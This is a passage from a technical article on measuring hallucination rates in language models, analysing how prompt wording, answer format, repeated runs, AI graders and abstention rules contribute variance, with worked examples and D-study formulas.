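Ganesh and colleagues call the share of questions whose answer changed *ambiguity*. A question counts if any two versions of the prompt lead to different answers, so ambiguity tends to rise with the number of versions. If a model departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, about 10% of questions will show a change with two versions, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. This makes ambiguity hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of versions. A switch from one wrong option to another also counts, although it leaves the hallucination rate unchanged.

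*Self-consistency* is more useful for a variance analysis. It is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer to a question, and it doesn't systematically rise or fall as the evaluator adds versions. When it is calculated for verdicts instead of answers, it also gives the variance within questions. If two versions lead to different verdicts 20% of the time, that variance is half that, or 0.10.

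Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-sensitive when its self-consistency is below 0.8. By this measure, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, but the answer key has Claudette Colvin. On Med-HALT, many more of the answers were unstable, often switching between different numbers. Models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in stability. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, but Llama2 changed its answer on about 60% of the questions, roughly twice as many as Llama3.

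These models are all old now. The most recent are from the Llama 3 family, released in 2024, and the largest has 30 billion parameters. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, from October 2026, found similar instability in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which are newer but still small. It started from questions the models had answered wrongly and tried paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings. The models answered 62% of these questions correctly in at least one of the new attempts.

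That doesn't mean rewording would remove 62% of hallucinations. Among questions that at least one attempt corrected, the median share of paraphrases that led to the right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. The study also left out questions the models had answered correctly at first, and the models would presumably get some of those wrong after rewording. The overall hallucination rate could therefore stay about the same, as it did in the example with 100 questions.

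The small wording effect appears in stronger models. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, which measures accuracy rather than hallucination, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four equivalent prompts. That 1.4-point range is small compared with the differences between questions, but it could reorder models with nearly equal scores. Messing also cites a study in which minor changes to the order of the answer options moved models by up to eight places in the MMLU ranking.

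The error in a comparison between models shows why a larger benchmark doesn't necessarily solve this. For one format with no grader, it is

σ²(δ) = σ²(mq)/n_q + σ²(mw)/n_w + σ²(mqw,e)/(n_q × n_w)

where n_q and n_w are the numbers of questions and wordings. Suppose σ²(mqw,e) is 0.1, which is large, and σ²(mw) is 0.0004. With 500 questions and one wording, the large component adds an error of 1.4 percentage points, and 5,000 questions would cut it to 0.4. The small one adds two points in both cases, because it reflects how well each model does with that wording in general. Only more wordings reduce it.

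### Separating wording from repeated runs

An answer that changes when a prompt is reworded might also have changed on a second run of the original prompt. Ganesh and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the probability the model assigned to each option and choosing the most probable one. Running the same prompt again would give the same answer, so the changes they found come from differences between the prompts.

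The 62% in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* is harder to interpret because some attempts used random sampling. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on any run has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30 independent runs, even if the wording never changes. Some apparent corrections may therefore be due to chance rather than wording.

In the earlier example, two runs of the same wording disagreed on 12% of verdicts, which gave a chance variance of 0.06. Suppose two different wordings disagree on 20%, which gives a total variance of 0.10. The difference, 0.04, is the variance due to wording and its interactions with models and questions. A study with one run per wording might attribute all of the disagreement to wording, even though chance would account for 60% of it.

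The comparison should use verdicts rather than the text of the answers, because many changes in the text don't affect whether the answer is true. When *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* compared word-choice settings, Llama's responses were identical only 34% of the time, but the labels for its errors agreed 85% of the time.

Chance variation can also differ between topics. In Messing's safety test, the variance between repeated runs was 0.001 for questions about specialised advice and 0.033 for those about sex crimes. The test measured harmful content, but a factual benchmark could have similar differences. If so, repeating only the easy questions would underestimate the noise, so the repeated questions should come from every subject area and level of difficulty.

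### Wordings that push a model to answer

Some changes of wording affect what the model is supposed to do. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 800 artificial images in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. Each image lacked the thing the prompt asked about, such as a readable name on a badge, a legible clock or a microphone. The researchers used five increasingly insistent prompts with every image and counted a hallucination when a model supplied the missing name or time or said the missing object was there.

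| Model | Hallucination rate, mildest prompt | Hallucination rate, most insistent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.1–14.6% | 14.1–14.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 1.5% | 0.1% |

These effects are far larger than those of ordinary paraphrases and differ between models. The gap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B grew from about 9 points to about 27. Gemma's rate rose to 13.5% with the middle prompt before falling almost to zero, so testing only the mildest and most insistent prompts would have missed its highest rate.

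Jiang and colleagues describe tone as the only thing that changed, but the prompts differ in other ways. For the badges, the mildest prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no. The next asks the model to copy out the name, and the most insistent demands the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". For the missing objects, the fourth prompt adds, "When uncertain, err on the side of PRESENT." A model that answers PRESENT when unsure has followed that instruction, although its answer is still false.

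As a practical test, two wordings belong in the same universe if the best response is the same under both. "Which year was the treaty signed?" and "In what year did the countries sign the treaty?" pass. Two requests to copy out an unreadable name fail if only one of them forbids the model to say that the name is unreadable. Tone alone may matter much less. In Zhong and colleagues' authorship study, emotional and authoritative prompts barely changed one model's error rate.

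Inviting a model to say "I don't know" also changes its best response. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, the invitation made uncertain labels much more common and reduced the share of errors that were always confident and never corrected from 36% to 4%. But the study labeled a question uncertain if the model never answered it correctly and expressed doubt at least once across all the wordings and settings. The reduction therefore doesn't show how much the hallucination rate would drop if every prompt contained the invitation.

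Pressure, like permission to abstain, is best treated as a fixed facet, with a separate hallucination rate for each level. Mixing insistent prompts with paraphrases would make the wording component depend mainly on how many insistent prompts the evaluator wrote. Results for insistent prompts are useful because some people write that way, and a company that knows how often its users do so can weight the rates accordingly.

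### The same question in four formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) converted 11,842 exam questions into multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each question had three paraphrases in each format, and a model counted as solving the question in that format if it got at least two of them right. They measured accuracy rather than a hallucination rate. The table gives the results for GLM4-9B, a small language model, before and after two kinds of further training.

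| Format | Original model | Trained on multiple choice only | Trained on all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 52.7% |
| True or false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Open question | 26.6% | 26.6% | 34.2% |

Guessing can explain the original model's advantage on true-or-false questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it answers k + (1 − k)/2 of the questions correctly. A score of 62.6% corresponds to k = 25%, which is almost exactly the original model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank and open questions.

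Guessing doesn't fully explain the multiple-choice result. With four options, the same reasoning gives k = 30% if the model repeats its guess in all three paraphrases, and 38% if it guesses afresh each time. Both estimates exceed the 25% to 27% from the formats without options. The remaining advantage probably comes from the options themselves, which let a model recognise an answer it couldn't produce or rule out implausible ones. Some of the original exams offer more than four options per question, which makes guessing less successful and the remaining advantage larger.

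The original model solved 77% of the questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four. Guessing could explain much of the 77%, since a model that knew 25% of the answers and guessed the rest in the multiple-choice and true-or-false formats would solve about 70% in at least one format. The 12% is better evidence of an interaction between question and format, because a model that knew 25% of the answers regardless of format would solve at least 25% in all four. Conversion errors may explain some of the shortfall, since human checkers found that about 8% of the rewritten questions did not preserve the original answer.

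The two trained versions show how format can affect a comparison between models. The version trained on multiple choice leads by only half a point on that format, while the version trained on all four formats leads by almost eight points on open questions. On a multiple-choice leaderboard, the two would look equally good and both better than the original, even though multiple-choice training did not improve open answers.

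Larger models may be less sensitive to format. GLM4-32B solved 26% of the questions in all four formats, compared with 12% for the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. It solved 90% in at least one format, so a large gap remains.

### Room to abstain and number of claims

Accuracy doesn't measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and a forced-choice format hides differences in that behavior. Suppose two models each know 40% of the answers. If the test makes them choose among four options, both guess the rest and give a false answer to 45% of the questions. On open questions with permission to abstain, one model makes up an answer whenever it lacks one, so its hallucination rate is 60%. The other declines three quarters of the questions it can't answer, so its rate is 15%.

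Multiple choice can raise or lower a hallucination rate compared with open answers. The rate rises for a model that would abstain when unsure but has no option to, and falls for a model that would guess anyway, because some of its guesses among the listed options are right. Even when "I don't know" is listed, a model may choose it more or less often than it would write a refusal itself.

Longer answers can raise, lower or leave unchanged the measured hallucination rate, depending on what the evaluator counts. Suppose a short answer gives only the requested fact, which is false 20% of the time. A paragraph gives the same fact with the same risk and adds seven easier claims, each with an independent 3% chance of being false. The paragraph's hallucination rate is still 20% if the evaluator counts only the requested fact, but it is about 5% if they count individual claims and 35% if they count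 paragraphs with at least one false claim.

### The gap in ReactBench

In *ReactBench*, accuracy was 19% to 28% on short-answer questions and 50% to 65% on multiple choice, but the gap can't be attributed to format alone because the questions were not matched. For example, one short-answer question asks how many cranes are in an image, and the only correct answer is 18. The multiple-choice question offers ranges, and the correct one is 16 to 19. Across the counting task, average accuracy was 23.8% on exact counts and 50.9% on ranges.

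Other questions differ in what they suggest about the answer. One image shows a skateboard after the researchers removed its wheels. The multiple-choice question asks what the wheels are made of, but one option is that there are no wheels, which hints that the question may contain a false assumption. A short-answer question asks whether there are "wheels or chicken wings" under the board. The correct reply is "neither", which the model has to produce without being given it as an option.

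Guessing helps explain some of the results. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions ranged from 59% to 67% across the four tasks. If yes and no were correct equally often, adjusting for guessing lowers this to 18–34%, close to short-answer accuracy. The same adjustment for four options leaves multiple-choice accuracy at 34–53%, still well above short-answer accuracy. The remaining gap could come from hints in the options, easier questions, stricter marking of short answers, or the format itself.

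### The form of the source material

The format of the input can matter as well as that of the answer. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated environments, where software can check every answer against the true state of the world. One set of tests describes rooms and the objects in them, either as a structured text list or as a map drawn with keyboard characters. These are hallucination rates from those tests, with GPT-5.5, o3 and o4-mini using extended reasoning.

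| Model | Text list | Character map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 39.5% |

All 15 model settings in the study had higher rates with the map, but the increase ranged from about 1 to 21 percentage points. Rough variance components estimated from the published rates are about 60 squared percentage points for models, 17 for input format, and 15 for the interaction between them, which includes sampling error.

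A sizeable interaction can leave the ranking mostly unchanged. The two sets of rates correlate at about 0.97 because the map mostly widened the existing gaps between models. GPT-5.5's rate rose by 2 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by almost 21, but the odds of a hallucination nearly tripled for both, so that part of the interaction disappears on the log-odds scale.

Some differences remain on either scale. Claude Opus 4.6's odds rose by only about a third, so it was behind o3 and o4-mini with the list but ahead of them with the map. The gaps are only about one percentage point, which is also about the standard error of a 5% rate with a few hundred questions per format, so the change of order is weak evidence about these three models.

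The interaction also depends on the type of question. Models could nearly always tell from the map whether an object was present. When counting objects from the map, o3-mini stayed almost 100% accurate, while the accuracy of GPT models without extended reasoning dropped to between 13% and 25%. Averaging over question types would hide most of this difference.

The overall rates that Liu, Gangal and colleagues report fit the rates by format only if about half the answers came from the list, a third from the map, and a sixth from another version called "memory". The formats therefore did not have the same mix of questions or repetitions, which could explain part of the difference between list and map.

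The memory version is even less suitable for measuring the effect of format. It combines the list and the map but also adds earlier observations, so the model has more to read and must track changes over time. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate rose to 21.3% in this version, but the extra information and harder task may account for much of the increase.

When a system searches for documents before it answers, the wording of a question can also change which documents it finds. Ganesh and colleagues tested this by giving the models a Wikipedia search and paraphrasing the questions. The search matched words, so paraphrases sometimes retrieved different documents. Retrieval reduced hallucinations overall, but some errors that had been the same under every wording became unstable. Search results changed most often for the unstable questions. To measure the effect of wording on the model alone, an evaluator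 would have to keep the retrieved documents the same. Someone evaluating the complete system should let them vary, since they will vary for its users.

### When the answer instruction is missing

In Messing's study, including the fifth MMLU prompt, the one without the instruction to answer with a letter, would raise wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. If the other components stayed the same, this one prompt would make the variance due to wording more than eighty times as large.

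The 70% is a poor measure of how sensitive the models were to phrasing, because it combines the effects of the missing instruction, the length limit and the scoring rule. The scoring rule counted cut-off replies as wrong, but some of them would probably have ended with the right option if the length limit had been higher.

The same replies would affect a hallucination rate differently. A reply that breaks off before making any claim contains nothing false, so it would count as free of hallucination in a rate calculated over all questions. The fifth prompt would then appear to make the models more truthful, even though it had only stopped them from finishing. If the reply had already made a false statement before breaking off, it would count as a hallucination only if the grader checked more than the final answer.

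Whether the fifth prompt belongs in the analysis depends on what the analysis is meant to show. Messing was right to leave it out of an estimate of how much equivalent phrasings matter. But if a company's own software sends prompts without the instruction and has the same length limit, the failures are part of how its system performs, and the test should include them. These failures should still be counted separately as unfinished answers, because the remedy would be a longer limit or a clearer instruction rather than a more knowledgeable model.

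## How much comes from the grader and the scoring rule

Different graders can produce very different hallucination rates from the same answers. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three AI models grade nine models' answers to 860 requests about supplied documents. Each grader decided whether the document supported every claim in an answer. Averaged over the nine models, the share of answers with unsupported content was 16% according to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 22% according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% according to GPT-4o. These rates cover all answers, including evasive ones, which count as supported if they make no unsupported claim.

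An analysis of variance on the 27 published rates gives variance components of about 90 squared percentage points for models, 62 for graders and 7.5 for the model-by-grader interaction, which includes sampling error. With one grader, G is therefore about 0.92 but Φ is only about 0.56. Results from any one of the three graders would rank these models fairly well, but wouldn't show whether a model's rate was nearer 15% or 30%. The grader component is only a rough estimate because it is based on three graders.

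Graders can differ in four ways, which have different consequences when all models answer the same questions and all graders mark every answer.

| Component | Changes the level of the rates | Can change the ranking | Shrinks with more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness, σ²(g) | Yes | No | No |
| Strictness towards particular models, σ²(mg) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disagreement about particular questions, σ²(qg) | Yes | No | Yes |
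| Disagreement about particular answers, σ²(mqg) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A grader that is stricter towards some models than others does the most damage to a leaderboard, because this can change the ranking and adding questions doesn't reduce it. In the study by Jacovi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when it graded its own answers and fourth with either of the other graders. Chance may explain much of this apparent self-preference, because the model ranked fourth with all three graders on the 859 private requests. On average, though, the graders scored their own answers 3.23% higher than those of other models.

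In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful content, three AI graders labelled 141 answers from four models as safe or unsafe. Differences in the graders' overall strictness were the largest component, accounting for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. The interaction between answer and grader accounted for 16.7%, and the interaction between grader and the wording of its instructions for 12.4%. Together these make up 73%, a total that stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one grader.

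Those shares describe an average over 141 answers. On a single verdict, disagreement about particular answers is more than 50 times as large as the difference in overall strictness, but averaging divides that disagreement by 141 and does not reduce the difference in strictness. The labels concern safety. Because the analysis pools the four models without estimating σ²(mg), it shows how much graders can shift the measured level but does not show whether they change the models' rankings.

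### Why more questions can't replace a second grader

For one prompt wording and one answer format, the error in a comparison between models is

σ²(δ) = σ²(mq)/n_q + σ²(mg)/n_g + σ²(mqg)/(n_q × n_g) + σ²(e)/(n_q × n_g × n_r)

where n_g is the number of graders and n_r is the number of times each grader marks each answer. With one grader, every term except σ²(mg) shrinks towards zero as the evaluator adds questions. G can therefore never exceed

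σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mg)]

If a grader marks down one model's answers because of their phrasing, adding questions does not reduce that bias. In the invented benchmark with σ²(m) = 0.0025, suppose graders' strictness towards particular models has a standard deviation of two percentage points, so σ²(mg) = 0.0004. With one grader, G then cannot exceed 0.86, however many questions there are. Other facets with a single condition limit G in a similar way.

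The cap applies only when graders are a random facet. For a company that will always use the same grader, enough questions can bring G close to 1.

Anand measured the cap with 350,000 scores from nine AI graders. The questions came from three public benchmarks of general assistant quality (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set that Anand chose because its questions separated systems well. On each public set, 42 systems answered the same questions, and every grader scored every answer three times on a scale of 0 to 5. The scores are quality ratings, so the values below may not apply to verdicts on factual errors, although the algebra does.

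| Question set | Cap on G, nine graders | Cap on G, six current graders | Smallest detectable difference, 30 questions and one grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.63 points |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.58 points |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 0.71 points |
| Selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1.24 points |

With all nine graders, no set reaches the usual threshold of 0.8, however many questions an evaluator adds. Without the weak grader, the outdated one and the duplicate, three of the four sets do. The maximum each set can reach is uncertain. For MT-Bench with six graders, the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

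A cap of 0.600 means that σ²(mg) is two thirds of σ²(m). Averaging over three graders would raise the cap to 0.82, yet Anand calculates that MT-Bench needs 25 graders to reach 0.8 with 30 questions. This is because the model-by-question interaction alone limits G to about 0.82 with 30 questions, so the graders' share of the error has to be almost zero. If the six current graders are treated as the whole universe of graders, the requirement falls to five graders.

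The *smallest detectable difference* in the table is the gap that two systems' scores must exceed before an evaluator can be 95% confident that the systems differ:

1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

The error variance is doubled because both systems' scores contain error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. With one of the nine graders, the smallest detectable difference on MT-Bench would fall only from 0.63 to about 0.47 points, even with unlimited questions. In the invented hallucination benchmark, the smallest detectable difference with one grader and unlimited questions would still be 5.5 percentage points.

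Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. After conversion to the same scale, their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were smaller than the detectable difference of 0.63. That threshold comes from the nine-grader panel and would probably be lower with current graders, so some of the 17 might exceed the lower threshold, although their median is far below 0.63.

Graders' preference for their own answers explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the interaction variance σ²(mg) in this study. Barring models from grading themselves is sensible, but it would leave most of the interaction in place. Adding copies of the same grader would not remove it either. When the same model was reached through two providers, the disagreement between the two copies was at most 5% of that between distinct current models. In a separate panel of five graders with publicly available weights, graders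 from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family.

### Changing how graders score

The scoring method mattered more than the number of graders. When Anand replaced the general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some categories, the cap rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. The number of graders needed for a G of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. Because several things changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the reference answers contributed.

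The cap was close to 1 when graders compared two answers instead of scoring one at a time. Four graders compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. After Anand removed incomplete data, 11 systems remained and the cap was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Graders who choose the better of two answers don't have to agree on what deserves a 3 or a 4. But the order of the answers introduced a new bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the advantage was 25 points. Showing every pair in both orders balances out this advantage.

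Graders could also choose which of two answers contains less hallucination. That would help rank models but wouldn't measure their hallucination rates, because a model can win every comparison and still hallucinate in most of its answers.

Human graders also have a cap. Anand analysed SummEval, a collection of news summaries scored by people, and found that σ²(mg) was 0.34 times σ²(m) for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 times for AI graders. These ratios imply one-grader caps of about 0.75 for experts, 0.60 for crowd workers and 0.88 to 0.93 for AI graders. SummEval is an old dataset and the comparison covers only one quality of its summaries, so it may overstate how well the AI graders do. The human results are still a reason to use more than one person when people mark hallucinations.

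### Agreement on factual verdicts

Graders agree best when they compare a short answer with a reference answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same label to 98.2% of 4,160 factual answers. Most disagreements involved answers that Gemini had labelled partly correct or "other". In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) chose a single grader for questions about facts that models must recall, after finding that it produced the same ranking as a panel of three different models.

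Graders can disagree more about longer answers, because they have to find every claim before checking it. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, four AI graders had a kappa of 0.77 to 0.79 with human labels on factual consistency. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), an AI grader was right about 92% of individual facts in short answers and 94% in long ones, so long answers are not always harder to grade once someone has split them into single facts.

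The choice of human annotator can matter as much as the choice of AI grader. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three AI graders with two annotators on whether sources supported claims. The graders agreed with one annotator 90% to 95% of the time and with the other 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. The two annotators labelled mostly different claims, so part of the gap may be due to the second annotator having harder claims rather than being more lenient.

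High agreement between human reviewers and a grader can also be weak evidence that the grader is accurate. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three people reviewed an AI grader's verdicts on individual claims and endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of them. The third reviewer's objections overlapped with the others' little more than chance would predict. The paper therefore treats the review as a limited check, not as proof that the grader is nearly perfect.

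Jacovi and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately, which is much more informative. They tested each grader with several sets of instructions on about 400 answers that people had already labelled. The labellers had found unsupported content in about one in seven. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with the last column calculated from the error rates.

| Instructions to the grader | Unsupported answers missed | Supported answers wrongly flagged | Agreement with people | Resulting hallucination rate |
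|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole answer | 94% | 1% | 85% | 2% |
| Judge each sentence | 53% | 12% | 82% | 17% |
| Judge each sentence very strictly | 32% | 17% | 81% | 25% |
| The same, followed by a second check | 18% | 39% | 64% | 46% |

The same grading model could have reported a hallucination rate of 2% or 46% for the same answers, depending on its instructions. The instructions that produced the highest agreement with people were nearly useless for finding hallucinations. A grader that approved everything would also have agreed with people about 85% of the time. Grading sentence by sentence caught far more errors, but it creates more chances for a false alarm when an answer is long.

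When the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are false, it also depends on how the grader splits an answer into claims. A paragraph with one false claim has a rate of 20% if the grader finds five claims in it and 10% if the grader finds ten. Graders that search the web also add variation through the pages they find. To separate these effects, an evaluator can first have several graders check the same claims against the same pages, then have each grader do its own splitting and searching.

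### Graders with many errors can hide differences between models

Suppose a grader misses a share a of the answers with hallucinations and wrongly flags a share b of the others. If a model's true hallucination rate is h, its measured rate is

b + h × (1 − a − b)

The measured difference between two models is therefore 1 − a − b times the real difference, where a and b are the grader's two error rates, provided each rate is the same for both models. The current version of the FACTS document benchmark averages two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report on 320 labelled answers imply that Gemini missed about 51% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged about 17% of the others, while GPT-5 missed about 32% and wrongly flagged about 27%. A real difference of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 3 points with Gemini and 4 with GPT-5.

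Gemini flagged 23% of the test answers, and people flagged 21%. The two rates were close because Gemini's false alarms only slightly outnumbered the hallucinations it missed. A correct average rate is therefore weak evidence that a grader can tell good models from bad ones.

Averaging two graders reduces the effect of their individual preferences, but if both graders shrink a difference, the average will too. Cheng and colleagues also replaced the three graders of the original benchmark, so a model's scores on the two versions aren't comparable even though the requests are the same.

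### Errors that all the graders share

Mistakes that all the graders make don't appear in any grader component, because they cause no disagreement between graders. If every grader wrongly flags the same answer, for example, the mistake adds to the apparent model-by-question interaction.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models each answer 300 questions. One person marked all 900 answers for factual correctness and a second person marked 300 of them, and the kappa between the two was 0.808. Seven AI graders then compared the answers with short reference answers, using different instructions.

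Under one set of instructions, anything the reference didn't support counted as a hallucination, even a true detail such as George Eliot's real name in an answer about who wrote *Middlemarch*. Under the other, only contradictions and false specific claims counted. The table gives the share of all answers marked as hallucinations.

| Model that answered | Human label | GPT-5.4, support required | Average of seven graders, support required | Average of seven graders, factual correctness |
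|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 79% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 81% | 63% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 99% | 72% | 43% |

With the support instructions, all 21 combinations of grader and answering model gave rates that were too high. The excess ranged from 3 to 48 percentage points and averaged about 20. A G-study would detect the spread between graders, but not the error of about 20 points that they shared. Adding more graders of this kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it about 20 points too high.

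The three models kept the same ranking, but the ranking might change in other cases. When the researchers removed extra details from answers, the share of factually correct answers that a grader wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A model that adds more true details would therefore look less truthful to every grader. The instructions about factual correctness removed most of the bias, but Llama-3-8B, one of the weaker graders, started to miss many errors. The other six graders' scores were only about two points too low on average.

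Shared errors remain common even when the instructions fit the task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, a task close to checking a claim against a document. Their answers were compared with the majority label from 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

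If the errors of k graders have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent graders. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2, and no number of similar graders could raise it above 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors were close calls. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in another panel, where ten graders were worth about 3.5. Neither model family nor prompt style simply explained the shared errors, so a panel from several developers may reduce disagreement over particular models and still repeat the same mistakes.

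A panel can be less accurate than its best member. On one of Kohli's datasets, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2%. Evaluators need human labels to discover this, and the labels have to follow the benchmark's intended definition of hallucination.

### What one grader's consistency measures

Coefficients of internal consistency measure whether the items on a grading checklist tend to rank answers in the same order. They need only one grader and no human labels, but without a second grader, the grader's mistakes show up as differences between answers, between checklist items, or both.

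In simulations, Zhu kept the share of wrong verdicts at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. The consistency coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A grader with 10% errors and one with 20% errors also had almost the same coefficient (0.451 and 0.457) when the second marked a more varied set of answers. Some mistakes can raise the coefficient. If a grader wrongly approves several lines of the same answer, those verdicts look consistent because they agree with one another.

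Comparing its marks with correct ones gives a much better description of the AI grader in Zhu's study. The grader wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those present. In hallucination testing, an evaluator could use the same two error rates to see whether a grader is too lenient or too strict, and to decide which instructions to rewrite.

### Counting abstentions can reverse two models

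Even when the grader judges every answer correctly, two scoring rules can rank the same models differently if they treat declined questions differently.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate, all questions | Hallucination rate, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| B | 40 | 24 | 36 | 24% | 37.5% |

B gives fewer false answers in total, but A is more often right when it answers. The same reversal appears in Cheng and colleagues' recall test, where GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4%. GPT-5 mini got about 16% of all questions wrong and Gemini about 22%, but among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 mini was wrong about 50% of the time and Gemini about 22%.

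The ranking of two models by accuracy can also reverse depending on whether declined questions are counted. On the same test, o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined more often, and it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3.

The grader also has to decide what counts as declining to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini as a grader with a person on 100 answers to unanswerable questions. They agreed on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the grader marked an answer as an abstention and the person marked it as an attempt to answer. The paper argues that this leniency doesn't favour any particular model, but all 100 answers came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so the check can't show how the grader treats other models.

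Such leniency could easily favour a model that hedges. If 8 of model A's 30 wrong answers begin with "I'm not sure, but" and then name something false, a grader that counts them as abstentions lowers A's rate over all questions from 30% to 22%. If model B never hedges, its rate stays at 24%, so A looks better than B. Evaluators should therefore specify in the grading instructions whether a hedged guess is an attempt, and check that decision on answers from several models.

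## Running the D-study to plan the evaluation

A D-study lets the evaluator compare the predicted errors of several plans before paying for any of them.

The main rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions the evaluation averages over. In a fully crossed design, the error in a comparison between models is

relative: σ²(δ) = σ²(mq)/n_q + σ²(mw)/n_w + σ²(mf)/n_f + σ²(mg)/n_g + σ²(res)/(n_q × n_w × n_f × n_g)

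where each n is a number of conditions and σ²(res) is the residual. The error in the level of a model's rate also includes the main effects:

absolute: σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(q)/n_q + σ²(w)/n_w + σ²(f)/n_f + σ²(g)/n_g

The complete formulas have a term for every interaction, such as σ²(mwg)/(n_w × n_g). The example below sets those extra terms to zero to keep the arithmetic short. A real D-study should include them, because an interaction between models, wordings and graders doesn't shrink when the evaluator adds questions, but would appear to if it were counted as part of the residual.

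The evaluator also has to know whether absolute or relative error matters. In Messing's examples, absolute error matters for AILuminate, which grades models against a safety threshold, and relative error matters for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

### An invented case

The variance components below are in squared percentage points. The hallucination rate covers all questions, and a refusal counts as no hallucination. Every format, such as a short answer, paragraph, email or table, needs a grader.

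| Facet | Interaction with models | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 500 |
| Wordings | 4 | 3 |
| Formats | 20 | 100 |
| Graders | 6 | 40 |

The model component is 30, so the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The residual is 1,200. The components add up to 2,303, about the variance of a right-or-wrong verdict when the average hallucination rate is 36%.

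An evaluator who asks 1,000 questions in one wording and one format, with one grader, gets a relative error of

400/1,000 + 4 + 20 + 6 + 1,200/1,000 = 31.6

and a G coefficient of 30/(30 + 31.6) = 0.49. The two largest components, 400 and 1,200, contribute only 1.6 between them, because the evaluation averages over a thousand questions. The other 30 comes from having one wording, one format and one grader. Even with unlimited questions, G could never pass 30/(30 + 30) = 0.50. This is the same kind of cap as the one for a single grader, but with three facets contributing to it.

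The evaluator can do better by spending the same 1,000 gradings per model differently. All three designs in the table use one wording.

| Questions | Formats | Graders | Relative standard error | G | Absolute standard error |
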